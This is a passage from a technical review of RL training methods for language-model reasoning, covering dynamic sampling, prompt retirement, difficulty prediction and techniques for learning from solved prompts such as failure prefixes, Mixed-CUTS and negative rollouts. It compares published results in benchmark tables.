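| Dynamic sampling | After sampling a full group | A full group, plus replacements | All-pass and all-fail groups, for one update |
| Retirement | After sampling a full group | None after retirement | Easy prompts, permanently |
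| Difficulty prediction | Before sampling, or after a first sample | Few or none | Depends on the rule |

### The price of a full batch

If 60 percent of groups are uniform, a developer who uses dynamic sampling needs 48/0.4 = 120 prompts on average to fill a batch of 48. At 16 answers per prompt, the developer generates 1,920 answers, 2.5 times as many as for an ordinary batch, and discards 1,152 of them. The multiple rises to five if 80 percent of groups are uniform, and to ten if 90 percent are.

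Sampling in rounds increases the number of answers the developer has to generate. Each round of 48 prompts yields about 19 mixed groups, so the developer usually needs three rounds, or 2,304 answers, and ends up with about ten mixed groups too many. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) keep the surplus prompts for the next step.

Training time rises less than the number of sampled answers because the update takes no longer. For Yoo and colleagues' largest model, the update took 40 of the 194 seconds in a step, so sampling 2.5 times as many answers would make each step up to 2.2 times as long.

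Ordinary training could use the same 1,920 answers for two and a half updates with about 19 mixed groups each, which also adds up to 48. Dynamic sampling therefore yields the same number of informative groups per answer but collects them into one larger update. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, left it out of their experiments because they considered its effect similar to that of a larger batch. It would also have slowed their system down, since the other machines would have had to wait for any machine that happened to draw many uniform groups. When they reproduced DAPO for comparison, they sampled 80 prompts instead of 48 and dropped the uniform groups, which still left more than 768 answers.

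Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, avoid repeated rounds by adjusting the number of prompts from one step to the next:

$$B_m = \lambda B_{m-1} + (1-\lambda)\frac{B'}{B''}B_{m-1}$$

Here $B_m$ is the number of prompts to sample at step *m*, *B*′ is the target size of the useful batch, *B*″ is its current size, and *λ* is 0.9. With a target of 64 and 60 percent uniform groups, the number of prompts sampled starts at 64, rises to 74 at the next step, and gradually approaches 160. That is again 2.5 times the target, so the method shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of rollouts.

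### Predicting which prompts are easy

To save rollouts, a developer has to recognise an easy prompt before sampling a full group. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, do this with results from earlier epochs. They multiply the old counts of attempts and successes by a factor below 1, because the model has changed since then, and add the new ones. If *n* is the resulting number of attempts and *s* the number of successes, the estimated pass rate is

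$$\hat{p} = \frac{s + \alpha}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

The constants *α* and *β* keep the estimate from reaching exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the model once solved a prompt in 15 of 16 attempts and has now solved it in 5 of 8. With a factor of 0.8 and both constants set to 1, the estimate is 18/22.8, or 0.79. The number of answers to sample is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat{p}}$, within set limits, so a prompt with an estimate of 0.9 gets a third as many answers as one with an estimate of 0.1.

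Xiong and colleagues object that filtering wastes the discarded answers and often removes prompts whose answers all got the same grade only because few were sampled. For one model, the share of prompts with all answers correct fell from 35.3 percent with 4 answers per prompt to 10.2 percent with 256. About a quarter of the prompts therefore had failures that the small groups missed, but finding them took up to 64 times as many answers. This supports sampling more answers to hard prompts, where a rare success gives the model something new to learn from, more than it supports sampling more answers to easy ones.

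They report that their approach learns up to twice as fast as GRPO with the same total number of answers. It also gives hard prompts more weight in the update, so the prediction may account for only part of the speed-up.

Liu and colleagues predict difficulty from a first round of answers. When the model solved a problem every time in that round, there was a 70 to 80 percent chance that it would also do so in the second. They therefore skip the second round for some problems, chosen by how strongly later parts of an answer draw on earlier steps. Problems with low values on this measure tended to be ones the model always solved. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.7 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.3 percent for GRPO. But the method also changes how the model explores alternative solutions and how advantages are calculated, so this comparison doesn't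 isolate the effect of skipping easy problems.

### What ScaleRL found

The largest of these studies is by Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare training choices. They call the resulting recipe ScaleRL.

Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 48 prompts and 16 answers per prompt in each batch. They held back 1,000 problems and measured the average pass rate on them every 100 updates. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve:

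$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. The *asymptote*, *A*, is the pass rate the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours needed to make half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the fit gave *A* = 0.610, *B* = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542 GPU-hours. On this curve, a run has made 70 percent of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, 90 percent after 8,000 and 97 percent after 16,000.

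They first changed one choice at a time, starting from a baseline similar to GRPO without the KL penalty. Zero-variance filtering and retiring prompts with a pass rate of 0.9 or more (at least 15 correct answers in a group of 16) each raised the asymptote. The argument for retiring prompts is that, as the training set's developers observed, a prompt that has become too easy for a model usually stays too easy.

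Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and ran *leave-one-out* experiments, in which they returned one choice at a time to its baseline setting and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the rest of each run well. Most variants, including the one without zero-variance filtering, reached similar asymptotes. Across three repetitions of the full recipe, *A* varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

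Filtering may help a weak recipe but add little to a strong one, which would explain the two results. Numerical precision followed the same pattern. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61 in the first round of experiments, far more than the margin of error, but removing this change from the full recipe made little difference. Precision mattered again on a larger model, so a choice that seems redundant in one setting may matter in another.

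The early experiments may also have overstated the benefit. They began with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, although stable variants ran longer. At that length, much of the estimated ceiling is still extrapolated. The baseline also became unstable after about 3,500 hours, when more than a tenth of its answers hit the length limit. The margin of 0.02 comes from repeated runs of the stable final recipe, and fits to the less stable early runs may vary more.

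A margin of 0.02 is also two percentage points of pass rate, as large as many of the gains that researchers report for new methods. The leave-one-out runs therefore show that any effect of filtering on the ceiling is probably small within the full recipe, but they can't rule one out. They also don't test retirement directly, because none of the seven variants that Khatri and colleagues list in their comparison keeps the easy prompts.

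The variants differed more in how quickly they approached the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues refitted the curves with the same asymptote for every variant, the full recipe's curve was the steepest. Their summary therefore lists the choice of training data among the decisions that mainly affect efficiency. Reaching the same result sooner still helps a developer with a limited budget.

Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the asymptote from 0.610 to 0.645, which is more than the margin, but it took about four times as much computation to make half the gain. If dynamic sampling works mainly by enlarging the useful part of the batch, a developer can get the same benefit more simply by sampling a larger batch from the start.

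### Results that disagree or add conditions

Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, found no clear gain from dynamic sampling, which they call zero-variance filtering. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with and without it and took the best checkpoint of each run. The average over four benchmarks was 71.2 percent without it and 70.6 percent with it. Nearly all of the difference came from the AIME competition problems, where the model scored 61.3 percent without it and 58.1 percent with it. The 0.6-point gap in the average could easily be chance, given how much the results of Son and colleagues changed with the random seed. But dynamic sampling didn't score higher even though the comparison leaves out the compute needed to generate the extra answers.

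Mohri and colleagues' own method avoids uniform groups differently. It samples answers for the update with a probability proportional to the size of the advantage divided by the square root of the answer's length, so it never chooses an answer with an advantage of zero. If seven of eight equally long answers pass, the one failure gets half of the draws. The method then reweights the chosen answers so that the average update stays the same.

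This raised the small model's average from 71.2 to 74.0 percent without dynamic sampling, but the same method scored only 69.8 percent with dynamic sampling. The gains were 0.5 points for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.3 points for the one with 8 billion. A more consistent benefit was reaching a given accuracy with fewer tokens in the update, though the developer still has to generate all the answers first.

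Zhang and Stratos tested a stricter limit by keeping only mixed groups in which at least half the answers were wrong. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with groups of eight answers. Their method, ReNCE, makes each of the best answers in a group more likely relative to the lower-scoring ones, without using advantages. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

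| Training method | Keep all mixed groups | Keep only groups with at least half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 61.5 |

The stricter limit helped ReNCE but not DAPO. With the looser limit, ReNCE improved at first and then became unstable. Zhang and Stratos suggest that groups with few wrong answers provide too little contrast for ReNCE, and that DAPO's advantage values make it less sensitive to easy prompts.

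About two thirds of ReNCE's gain came from two AIME tests with 30 problems each, where accuracy rose by 8.3 points. The same change in the limit raised DAPO's accuracy by 7.5 points on one of these tests and lowered it by 5.0 on the other, so differences of this size need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

A strict limit also requires sampling many more answers. When the pass rate is 0.8, 83 percent of groups of eight are mixed, but only 6 percent are mixed with at least half the answers wrong. A developer who samples until the batch is full would need about 15 times as many answers per accepted group under this limit as when accepting any mixed group.

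Whether filtering matters also depends on the other terms in the loss. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an easy set of problems, with initial pass rates of 0.3 to 0.6, and on a hard set, where it solved each problem in at most one of 16 attempts. Combining a KL penalty with a bonus for high policy entropy gave the best results on the easy set but destabilised training on the hard set.

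Many groups on the hard set contain only failures, so without filtering, only these two terms act on them. The entropy bonus can then push the model towards long, random answers. Applying zero-variance filtering to the two terms reduced the instability but didn't remove it. Dropping the terms was more stable and gave higher rewards, so Cheng and colleagues used no zero-variance filter in their final recipe for either set. Their result mainly concerns unsolved prompts, but it shows that a filter can appear to help when the underlying problem is a term in the loss.

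They also found that the best group size depends on the developer's goal. On the easy set, the best group size was larger for getting all four test answers right than for getting at least one right. On the hard set, it was smaller. A developer who wants reliable answers may therefore do better to sample more answers to moderately easy prompts than to drop those prompts.

### Supplying harder prompts

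Dropping solved prompts leaves fewer to train on. If a developer retires 6,000 of 10,000 prompts and trains for the same number of steps, the model sees each remaining prompt 2.5 times as often, which can lead to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues found that with 6,000 training problems, performance on new problems kept improving as groups grew to 512 answers, but with only 500 problems, groups of that size led to overfitting and performance on new problems fell.

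A *difficulty-matched curriculum* replaces solved prompts with ones near the model's current ability. Some developers choose these prompts once, before training. According to Xiong and colleagues, one team kept only problems that the model solved in two to five of eight attempts. A curriculum can also adapt during training, as it does under the limit in ReNCE. Problems drop out of the batch as the model masters them, and problems it previously never solved enter once it starts to solve them.

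Harder problems don't always make better training material. Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on three mixtures of 5,000 problems. The model had failed each hard problem in all 128 attempts, while its pass rates were 0.3 to 0.6 on the easy problems and 0.6 to 0.9 on the very easy ones.

| Training mixture | Result |
|---|---|
| All hard | Performance fell substantially on easy and very easy problems |
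| Half hard, half easy | Largely prevented this fall, at a small cost on hard problems |
| Half hard, a quarter easy, a quarter very easy | No improvement over the second mixture, and sometimes worse on easy and hard problems |

This is a cleaner comparison than Kim and colleagues', which used two different data sets. It suggests that a developer should replace very easy problems with moderately easy ones rather than with the hardest available. But the third mixture also contains only half as many easy problems as the second, so it isn't clear whether the very easy problems did harm or merely displaced more useful ones.

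A developer can write a program that generates problems and their answers at an adjustable difficulty, rather than search for suitable problems. Suppose the task is to multiply two whole numbers, and the model's pass rate is 0.97 with three digits, 0.60 with four and 0.05 with five. In groups of eight answers to the same problem, 22 percent of groups would contain both right and wrong answers at three digits, 98 percent at four and 34 percent at five. The program could add a digit whenever the recent pass rate rises above 0.8 and remove one whenever it falls below 0.2. It would then move from three digits to four and stay there until the model improved.

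Cheng and colleagues cite RLVE (2025), which uses adaptive environments of this kind, as an example of scaling up training through the tasks themselves. These environments can generate a practically unlimited number of problems, but with limited variety. Longer multiplications, for example, mostly require applying the same method more carefully, so a model could keep earning informative rewards without learning anything useful for geometry. To find out whether adaptation itself helps, a developer would need to compare it with a fixed mixture of difficulties from the same generator, using the same amount of computation.

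### Whether retired skills decay

Retiring prompts may cause a model to forget what it no longer practises. In the mixture experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training only on hard problems damaged performance on easier ones. That experiment didn't test retirement directly. With retirement, the model has already learned to solve the dropped prompts during training, and a threshold of 0.9 leaves many moderately easy prompts in use. The risk of forgetting should be greatest late in training, when most of the remaining prompts are hard.

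Training on a problem doesn't guarantee that the model will keep solving it, either. Cheng and colleagues found that the model ended up almost never solving some problems in the easy set, even though every problem in that set had an initial pass rate of at least 0.3. They attribute this to interference, in which updates that help with one problem hurt another. Larger groups made progress more even across problems.

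The results of Khatri and colleagues are mildly reassuring. They chose their 1,000 test problems at random from the same collection as the training problems, so the test presumably included easy ones. Retiring easy problems raised the estimated ceiling on this test, so gains on other problems outweighed any forgetting of the easy ones. An average can still hide losses on particular skills, and the test covered only mathematics.

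Some prompts are retired even though the model doesn't solve them reliably. If the rule is applied to one group of 16 answers at a time, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.8 has a 14 percent chance of reaching the threshold of 15 correct answers in any one epoch, and a 37 percent chance of reaching it at least once in three. These mistakes accumulate because retirement is permanent.

Zhang and Stratos retire a prompt when more than 80 percent of its answers share the highest reward in the group. They give 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in the requested format and 0 for anything else. Taken literally, their rule would also retire a prompt if all eight answers were wrong but correctly formatted, since they would all share the top reward of 0.1. Counting correct answers instead would avoid this.

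A developer can check for decay by retesting a random sample of retired prompts. Generating one answer to each of 500 prompts takes less compute than a single batch of 768. If the average pass rate is 0.95, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a fall to 0.90 would be easy to detect. The developer should take the starting measurement from fresh answers at the time of retirement. The answers that triggered retirement include lucky ones, so comparing later results with them would make the model appear to have forgotten even if it had not changed.

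## Experiments that draw further learning from solved prompts

Dropping a solved prompt saves computation but gives up anything the model could still learn from it. Several teams have tried to use solved prompts instead. Some look for the model's rare mistakes, some make the model produce new ones, and others change only how the training method calculates advantages.

### Test scores that rise after training accuracy levels off

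A model can keep getting better at new problems after it has practically mastered the ones it trains on. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on that problem levelled off near 100 percent before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry problem instead, its training accuracy levelled off just as early, and its benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

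A pass rate near 100 percent still leaves some failures if the model makes enough attempts. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with a group of eight answers to each, or 1,024 answers. At a pass rate of 99 percent, about ten answers would be wrong, spread across about ten different groups. Over a thousand steps, training would produce roughly 10,000 failures.

The model keeps producing failures only if its answers keep varying. Wang and colleagues used training software that includes a bonus for high policy entropy. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and a higher sampling temperature added another 0.8.

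The researchers also considered whether the late gains were a case of *grokking*, in which a neural network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. Grokking depends heavily on techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, so they trained the model on the sail problem with different parts of the loss switched on and recorded the best MATH-500 score from each run.

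| Active parts of the loss | MATH-500 (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 |
| Reward | 71.8 |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6 |
| All four | 74.8 |

The reward had the largest effect. Weight decay made no difference, which counts against grokking. But the entropy bonus alone raised the score to 63.4 percent, even though it contains no information about which answers are right. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers properly. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues think better formatting may explain most of the improvement from some training examples, though training on the sail problem helped beyond that.

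Formatting is less likely to explain gains that come hundreds of steps later. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74 percent on MATH-500.

Kim and colleagues got a very different result with another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which gained almost nothing from ordinary training on problems it nearly always solved. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the sail problem alone and reported a gain of 6.9 points on their own set of benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 71.0 percent on MATH-500 in Wang's test but 83.5 percent in Kim's, which allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens. The test conditions therefore differed, and some of the 6.9 points may reflect adaptation to the conditions in Wang's test, such as a limit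 on answer length.

The sail problem also wasn't saturated at the start, since the untrained Qwen model gave the answer in the key, 12.8, in only 6 percent of its attempts. (The correct value is about 12.7, but correcting the key hardly changed the results.) The experiment therefore shows that a problem can remain useful after a model masters it during training, but not that problems a model has already mastered are useful to start with.

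### Starting from a rare mistake

Kim and colleagues made nearly solved problems useful by having the model continue from its own mistakes. Their method, *failure-prefix conditioning*, has five steps:

1. Sample many answers to each problem, and keep one wrong answer to each problem that the model nearly always solves.
2. Cut the wrong answer after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 percent of its length, which gives nine unfinished answers, or *prefixes*.
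3. Have the model complete each prefix 32 times, and measure the pass rate.
4. Keep the prefix with the pass rate closest to 0.5.
5. Train the model on the problem followed by this prefix, with the usual reward for reaching the correct answer.

Suppose a wrong answer is 1,000 tokens long. The model reaches the right result in 31 of 32 attempts when it continues from the first 100 tokens, in 17 when it continues from the first 400, and in only 3 when it continues from the first 700. The method keeps the first 400 tokens and treats them as part of the prompt, so training teaches the model to recover from them without teaching it to write them.

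The gain in signal follows from the weight *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. This weight applies because Kim and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO. For a problem that the model solves in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts, the weight is between 0.008 and 0.052. At a pass rate of 0.5 it is 0.25, or 5 to 32 times as large, but this larger weight is for solving the problem from a bad start. The problem's own pass rate has almost no room to rise, so the training is worthwhile only if the skill of recovering from bad starts carries over to other problems.

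To find suitable problems, the team sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The model solved 2,455 problems all 128 times, 2,147 problems 121 to 127 times, and 2,898 problems 120 times or fewer. The team called the last group unsaturated and built one prefix for each problem in the middle group. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on different data.

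| Training data | Average (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9 |
| 2,147 nearly solved problems, ordinary training | 40.7 |
| 2,898 unsaturated problems | 41.7 |
| 2,147 failure prefixes | 44.5 |
| Failure prefixes and unsaturated problems | 42.3 |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0 |

The prefixes worked about as well as new problems with pass rates near one half. When the team raised the length limit for answers to the new problems from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, the average for those problems rose to 44.4 percent. Counting the prefix towards the original limit lowered the score for prefixes to 44.3 percent.

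Training on a mixture of the prefixes and the unsaturated problems worked less well than training on the prefixes alone. Prefixes made up only 43 percent of the mixture, so in a run of the same length the model practises recovery less than half as much. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of the other problems also became saturated during training. The mixture still beat the unsaturated problems alone by 0.6 points, so adding the prefixes to a normal training set didn't reduce performance.

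The exact cutting point hardly mattered. Target pass rates of 0.25 and 0.75 gave averages of 44.2 and 43.9 percent, and cutting every wrong answer in half gave 44.3 percent. A developer can therefore skip steps 2 to 4, which took 1.94 billion tokens. Finding the wrong answers took another 3.32 billion, though the team estimates that 0.64 billion would be enough if sampling stopped at the first mistake. The method can't use 2,455 of the solved problems, more than half, because the model made no mistake on them in 128 attempts.

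The training taught the model to recover from a bad start, but it also made the model less likely to follow a good one. Kim and colleagues took 131 MATH-500 problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They had each model continue from the first 30 percent of one of its own wrong answers, and then from the first 30 percent of a correct one. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with starting from scratch.

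| Model | From a wrong start | From a correct start |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −12.0 | +20.0 |
| Trained on new medium problems | −16.9 | +19.1 |
| Trained on failure prefixes | −6.5 | +12.1 |

Every prefix in training came from a wrong answer, so the model may have learned to treat any preceding text as wrong. Including some prefixes from correct answers might counteract this, but the team didn't test it.

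Training on the first set of prefixes beyond 600 steps brought no further improvement. Sampling new mistakes from the improved model and training on those raised the average from 44.5 to 45.0 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

### Making the model take less likely steps

In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for failures by changing how the model chooses its tokens. Their sampling rule, CUTS, takes the five most likely tokens at each step, drops any with a probability below 0.03, and picks among the rest with equal probability. If the five probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.04, 0.007 and 0.003, three tokens remain, and the model picks its third choice 33 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. The model chooses the first five tokens of each answer by the ordinary rule so that the answer begins sensibly.

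*Mixed-CUTS* generates half of each group in the ordinary way and half with CUTS. If all eight ordinary answers pass but only six of the eight CUTS answers do, the group contains two failures and GRPO has something to compare. Liang and colleagues show that the variance of the rewards in the whole group is

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average rewards of the two halves, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are their variances. In the example this gives 0.109. They claim that the contrast between the two kinds of solution restores a signal even when every answer is correct. With pass/fail rewards that can't be right, because both averages are then 1, both variances are zero, and so is the total. The method helps on a solved prompt only if the unusual choices sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

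Liang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on the full MATH training set, with the models' long "thinking mode" switched off. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.7 percent with Mixed-CUTS and 26.6 percent with GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 28.1 and 22.8 percent.

Some of this improvement may come from the model returning to a way of reasoning it already had. Without this training, the larger model scored 42.1 percent on AIME25 in its thinking mode, almost the same as with Mixed-CUTS. Its answers also grew longer during Mixed-CUTS training, peaking at an average of over 1,800 tokens, compared with about 1,200 under GRPO.

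Harder problems helped far more than the new sampling rule. When the team trained the larger model on DAPO-17K, a collection of difficult problems, GRPO alone reached 54.1 percent on AIME25 and Mixed-CUTS reached 56.0 percent. Getting more out of easy prompts is therefore mainly useful to developers who have run out of suitable hard ones.

### Adding imaginary rewards

The cheapest approach leaves the answers alone and changes only the arithmetic. He and colleagues, who introduced the Advantage Collapse Rate, propose a method called Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). When the rate is above a threshold, initially 0.5, AVSPO adds made-up rewards to each uniform group before calculating its mean and standard deviation. For an all-pass group with *K* made-up rewards, the *k*-th one is

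$$v_k = 1 - \frac{k}{K+1}$$

*K*, the number of made-up rewards added to a group, is the group size times the square root of the collapse rate (the share of groups in the batch that are uniform), rounded up. If the collapse rate is 56.25 percent, a group of eight passing answers gets six made-up rewards, from 6/7 down to 1/7. The mean reward falls from 1 to 0.79, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.29, and each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.73.

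The made-up rewards don't belong to any actual answers, so the update has nothing to make less likely. It makes all eight answers more probable by the same amount per token, whether their reasoning is sound or muddled. In an all-fail group, the made-up rewards are slightly above zero, and every answer becomes less probable. As the earlier algebra for fixed advantages showed, such updates point in a useful direction when averaged over very many groups, but each one is mostly noise. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method biases the gradient but argue that this is better than no update.

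AVSPO reportedly outperforms GRPO by four to six percentage points on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. But many of the uniform groups in its training runs contained only failures, so these gains may come mainly from unsolved problems. Applying the made-up rewards only to all-pass groups would show whether those rewards help with solved problems.

*No Prompt Left Behind* (2026), which Yang and colleagues cite, introduces RL-ZVP, another way to change the advantages. It uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, to set them in groups whose rewards all tie. If each token in a passing answer gets a positive advantage in proportion to the entropy at that point, the update concentrates on the steps where the model was least sure and largely ignores routine ones. Unlike AVSPO, this can give tokens in the same answer different advantages, but it doesn't distinguish good steps from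 lucky ones. A mistake made where the model was unsure gets a large positive advantage if the answer still passes.

### Comparing the interventions on the same prompts

Yang and colleagues tested many of these ideas against each other. They built a training set of about 4,300 MATH problems that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight, and used it to train two Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. The interventions fall into four kinds:

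- *Data:* adding irrelevant information to the problem, or rephrasing it.
- *Rollouts:* raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, or asking the model for wrong answers.
- *Rewards:* adding a second score from a reward model, or from an LLM judge that assessed either the reasoning or how much an answer differed from the others.
- *Advantages:* adding *k* imaginary rewards of zero to the group, which they call zero-padding.

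They produced the wrong answers, or *negative rollouts*, by telling the model to solve the problem like a student with one subtle, plausible misconception and to follow it consistently to a wrong result. Each group had six ordinary answers and two negative ones. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions.

| Training method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
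|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Irrelevant information | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Higher temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Negative rollouts | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Reward-model score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Judge's score for reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Judge's score for diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Zero-padding, *k* = 2 | 29.15 | 32.90 |
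| Zero-padding, *k* = 3 | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 36.79 |

Negative rollouts had the highest average for both models. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison between negative rollouts and GRPO on the smaller model with three random seeds. GRPO scored between 28.93 and 29.74, and negative rollouts between 31.54 and 32.70, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The table uses GRPO's lowest run for the smaller model. On that model, higher temperature, the reward model and zero-padding with *k* = 2 all scored within GRPO's range, so their scores are not evidence of an improvement.

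The result for the larger model is less certain because it rests on one run. Nearly half of the gain in its average came from GPQA Diamond. GRPO lowered the score on that test from 38.9 to 31.3 percent, while negative rollouts raised it to 40.4. The test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of more than three percentage points. The two methods were close on the mathematics benchmarks. They tied on MATH-500, and negative rollouts scored one point higher on AIME24 and almost two points lower on AIME25. With this model, negative rollouts seem to have protected or improved other abilities more than they improved mathematics.

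On a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, negative rollouts averaged 25.63 and GRPO averaged 24.97. This 0.66-point difference is smaller than the gap between GRPO's best and worst runs on the small Qwen model.

Training on the solved problems with ordinary GRPO helped more than the theory might suggest. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AIME25 score from 13.1 to 27.4 percent. The model could probably still improve on some of the problems, because passing eight out of eight attempts doesn't guarantee a pass rate of 1. As in the Mixed-CUTS experiment, it may also have been recovering skills from its thinking mode. The model Kim and colleagues used already wrote long reasoning before training, which could explain why it gained almost nothing from nearly solved problems.

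Negative rollouts also helped when only part of the training set was saturated. Yang and colleagues mixed saturated and unsaturated problems in several proportions and added negative rollouts only to the saturated ones. The average was 1.8 to 3.1 points higher than with GRPO on the same mixture. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results, which used a different baseline. Their mixture of failure prefixes and unsaturated problems did worse than prefixes alone, but it also beat ordinary training on the unsaturated problems.

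### Non-zero advantages without new information

Zero-padding is a direct test of whether a non-zero advantage is enough. If all *G* answers in a group pass, adding *k* zeros gives each of them an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}$$

This grows with *k*, but it is the same for every answer. If update size were what mattered, adding more zeros should help, at least up to a point. Yang and colleagues tried several values of *k* on the 4-billion-parameter model.

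| Imaginary zeros (*k*) | Advantage of each passing answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.36 |

Every padded version did worse than GRPO, and two of the four did clearly worse than the untrained model. With eight zeros, the AIME25 score was 3.7 percent, down from 13.1 percent before training. Repeatedly strengthening a model's usual answers to easy problems can make it less able to solve hard ones. In contrast, the smaller model improved with *k* = 3, but that result comes from a single run.

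These results weaken the case for using AVSPO on solved prompts, since it also gives all passing answers the same positive advantage. They don't refute it, because AVSPO acts only when many groups are uniform, and its training batches also contained mixed groups, which provided real comparisons. Zero-padding, by contrast, was used on a training set of almost entirely solved prompts, so there was little to correct its errors.

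Having a failure in the group isn't enough either. Yang and colleagues also made negative rollouts in two ways that used less compute. In one, they replaced only the final result of a correct answer with a wrong one. In the other, they gave the model part of a solution and had it continue towards a wrong result chosen in advance.

| Source of the wrong answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
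|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Correct answer with the result replaced | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Continuation towards a chosen wrong result | 30.29 | 37.31 |
| Whole solution built on a misconception | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Replacing only the final result creates the same rewards as the full method but was worse than doing nothing. If two of eight answers are altered this way and the other six pass, each altered answer gets an advantage of −1.73 throughout, even where its reasoning is sound. The six untouched answers get +0.58 each, which cancels the two penalties, so reasoning that all eight share gains nothing on balance. Training then teaches the model only about the last line and penalizes whichever sound solutions the researchers happened to alter. In a solution built on a misconception, the reasoning is wrong too, so lowering its probability makes sense.

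The most consistently helpful methods gave the model reasoning that contained real mistakes. Failure prefixes use mistakes the model made unprompted, and the verifier then grades each attempt to recover. Negative rollouts use mistakes made on request, which take much less compute to obtain because the model needn't generate 128 answers to find one. But some may be mistakes the model would almost never make on its own, and training against those would be wasted. No experiment here compares the two methods on the same model and data.

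### Why Mixed-CUTS lost its lead

Liang and colleagues found that Mixed-CUTS beat GRPO by 15.1 points on AIME25 with the 4-billion-parameter model. When Yang and colleagues later tested the same model, it scored 10.7 percent with Mixed-CUTS and 27.4 percent with GRPO. Several differences between the two tests could explain the opposite results.

| | Liang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
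| Training problems | All of the MATH training set | Only problems solved eight times out of eight |
| Answers per group | 16 | 8 |
| Length limit, 1.7 billion parameters | 5,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Length limit, 4 billion parameters | 12,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Tokens allowed at each step in testing | Most likely tokens making up 80 percent of the probability, at most 20 | Most likely tokens making up 95 percent of the probability |

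The length limit could well explain why the two tests gave different results for the larger model. The later test allowed that model only a third as many tokens as the earlier one. Mixed-CUTS lengthens answers, so a tight limit could have cut off the reasoning it encourages. For the smaller model, the limits were similar, and Mixed-CUTS beat GRPO in both tests.

The limit on unlikely tokens during testing may also matter. Mixed-CUTS makes the model spread its probability over more tokens. A strict limit removes much of that extra randomness, and a looser one leaves more of it. This difference would put Mixed-CUTS at a disadvantage in the later test even if both teams had trained identical models.

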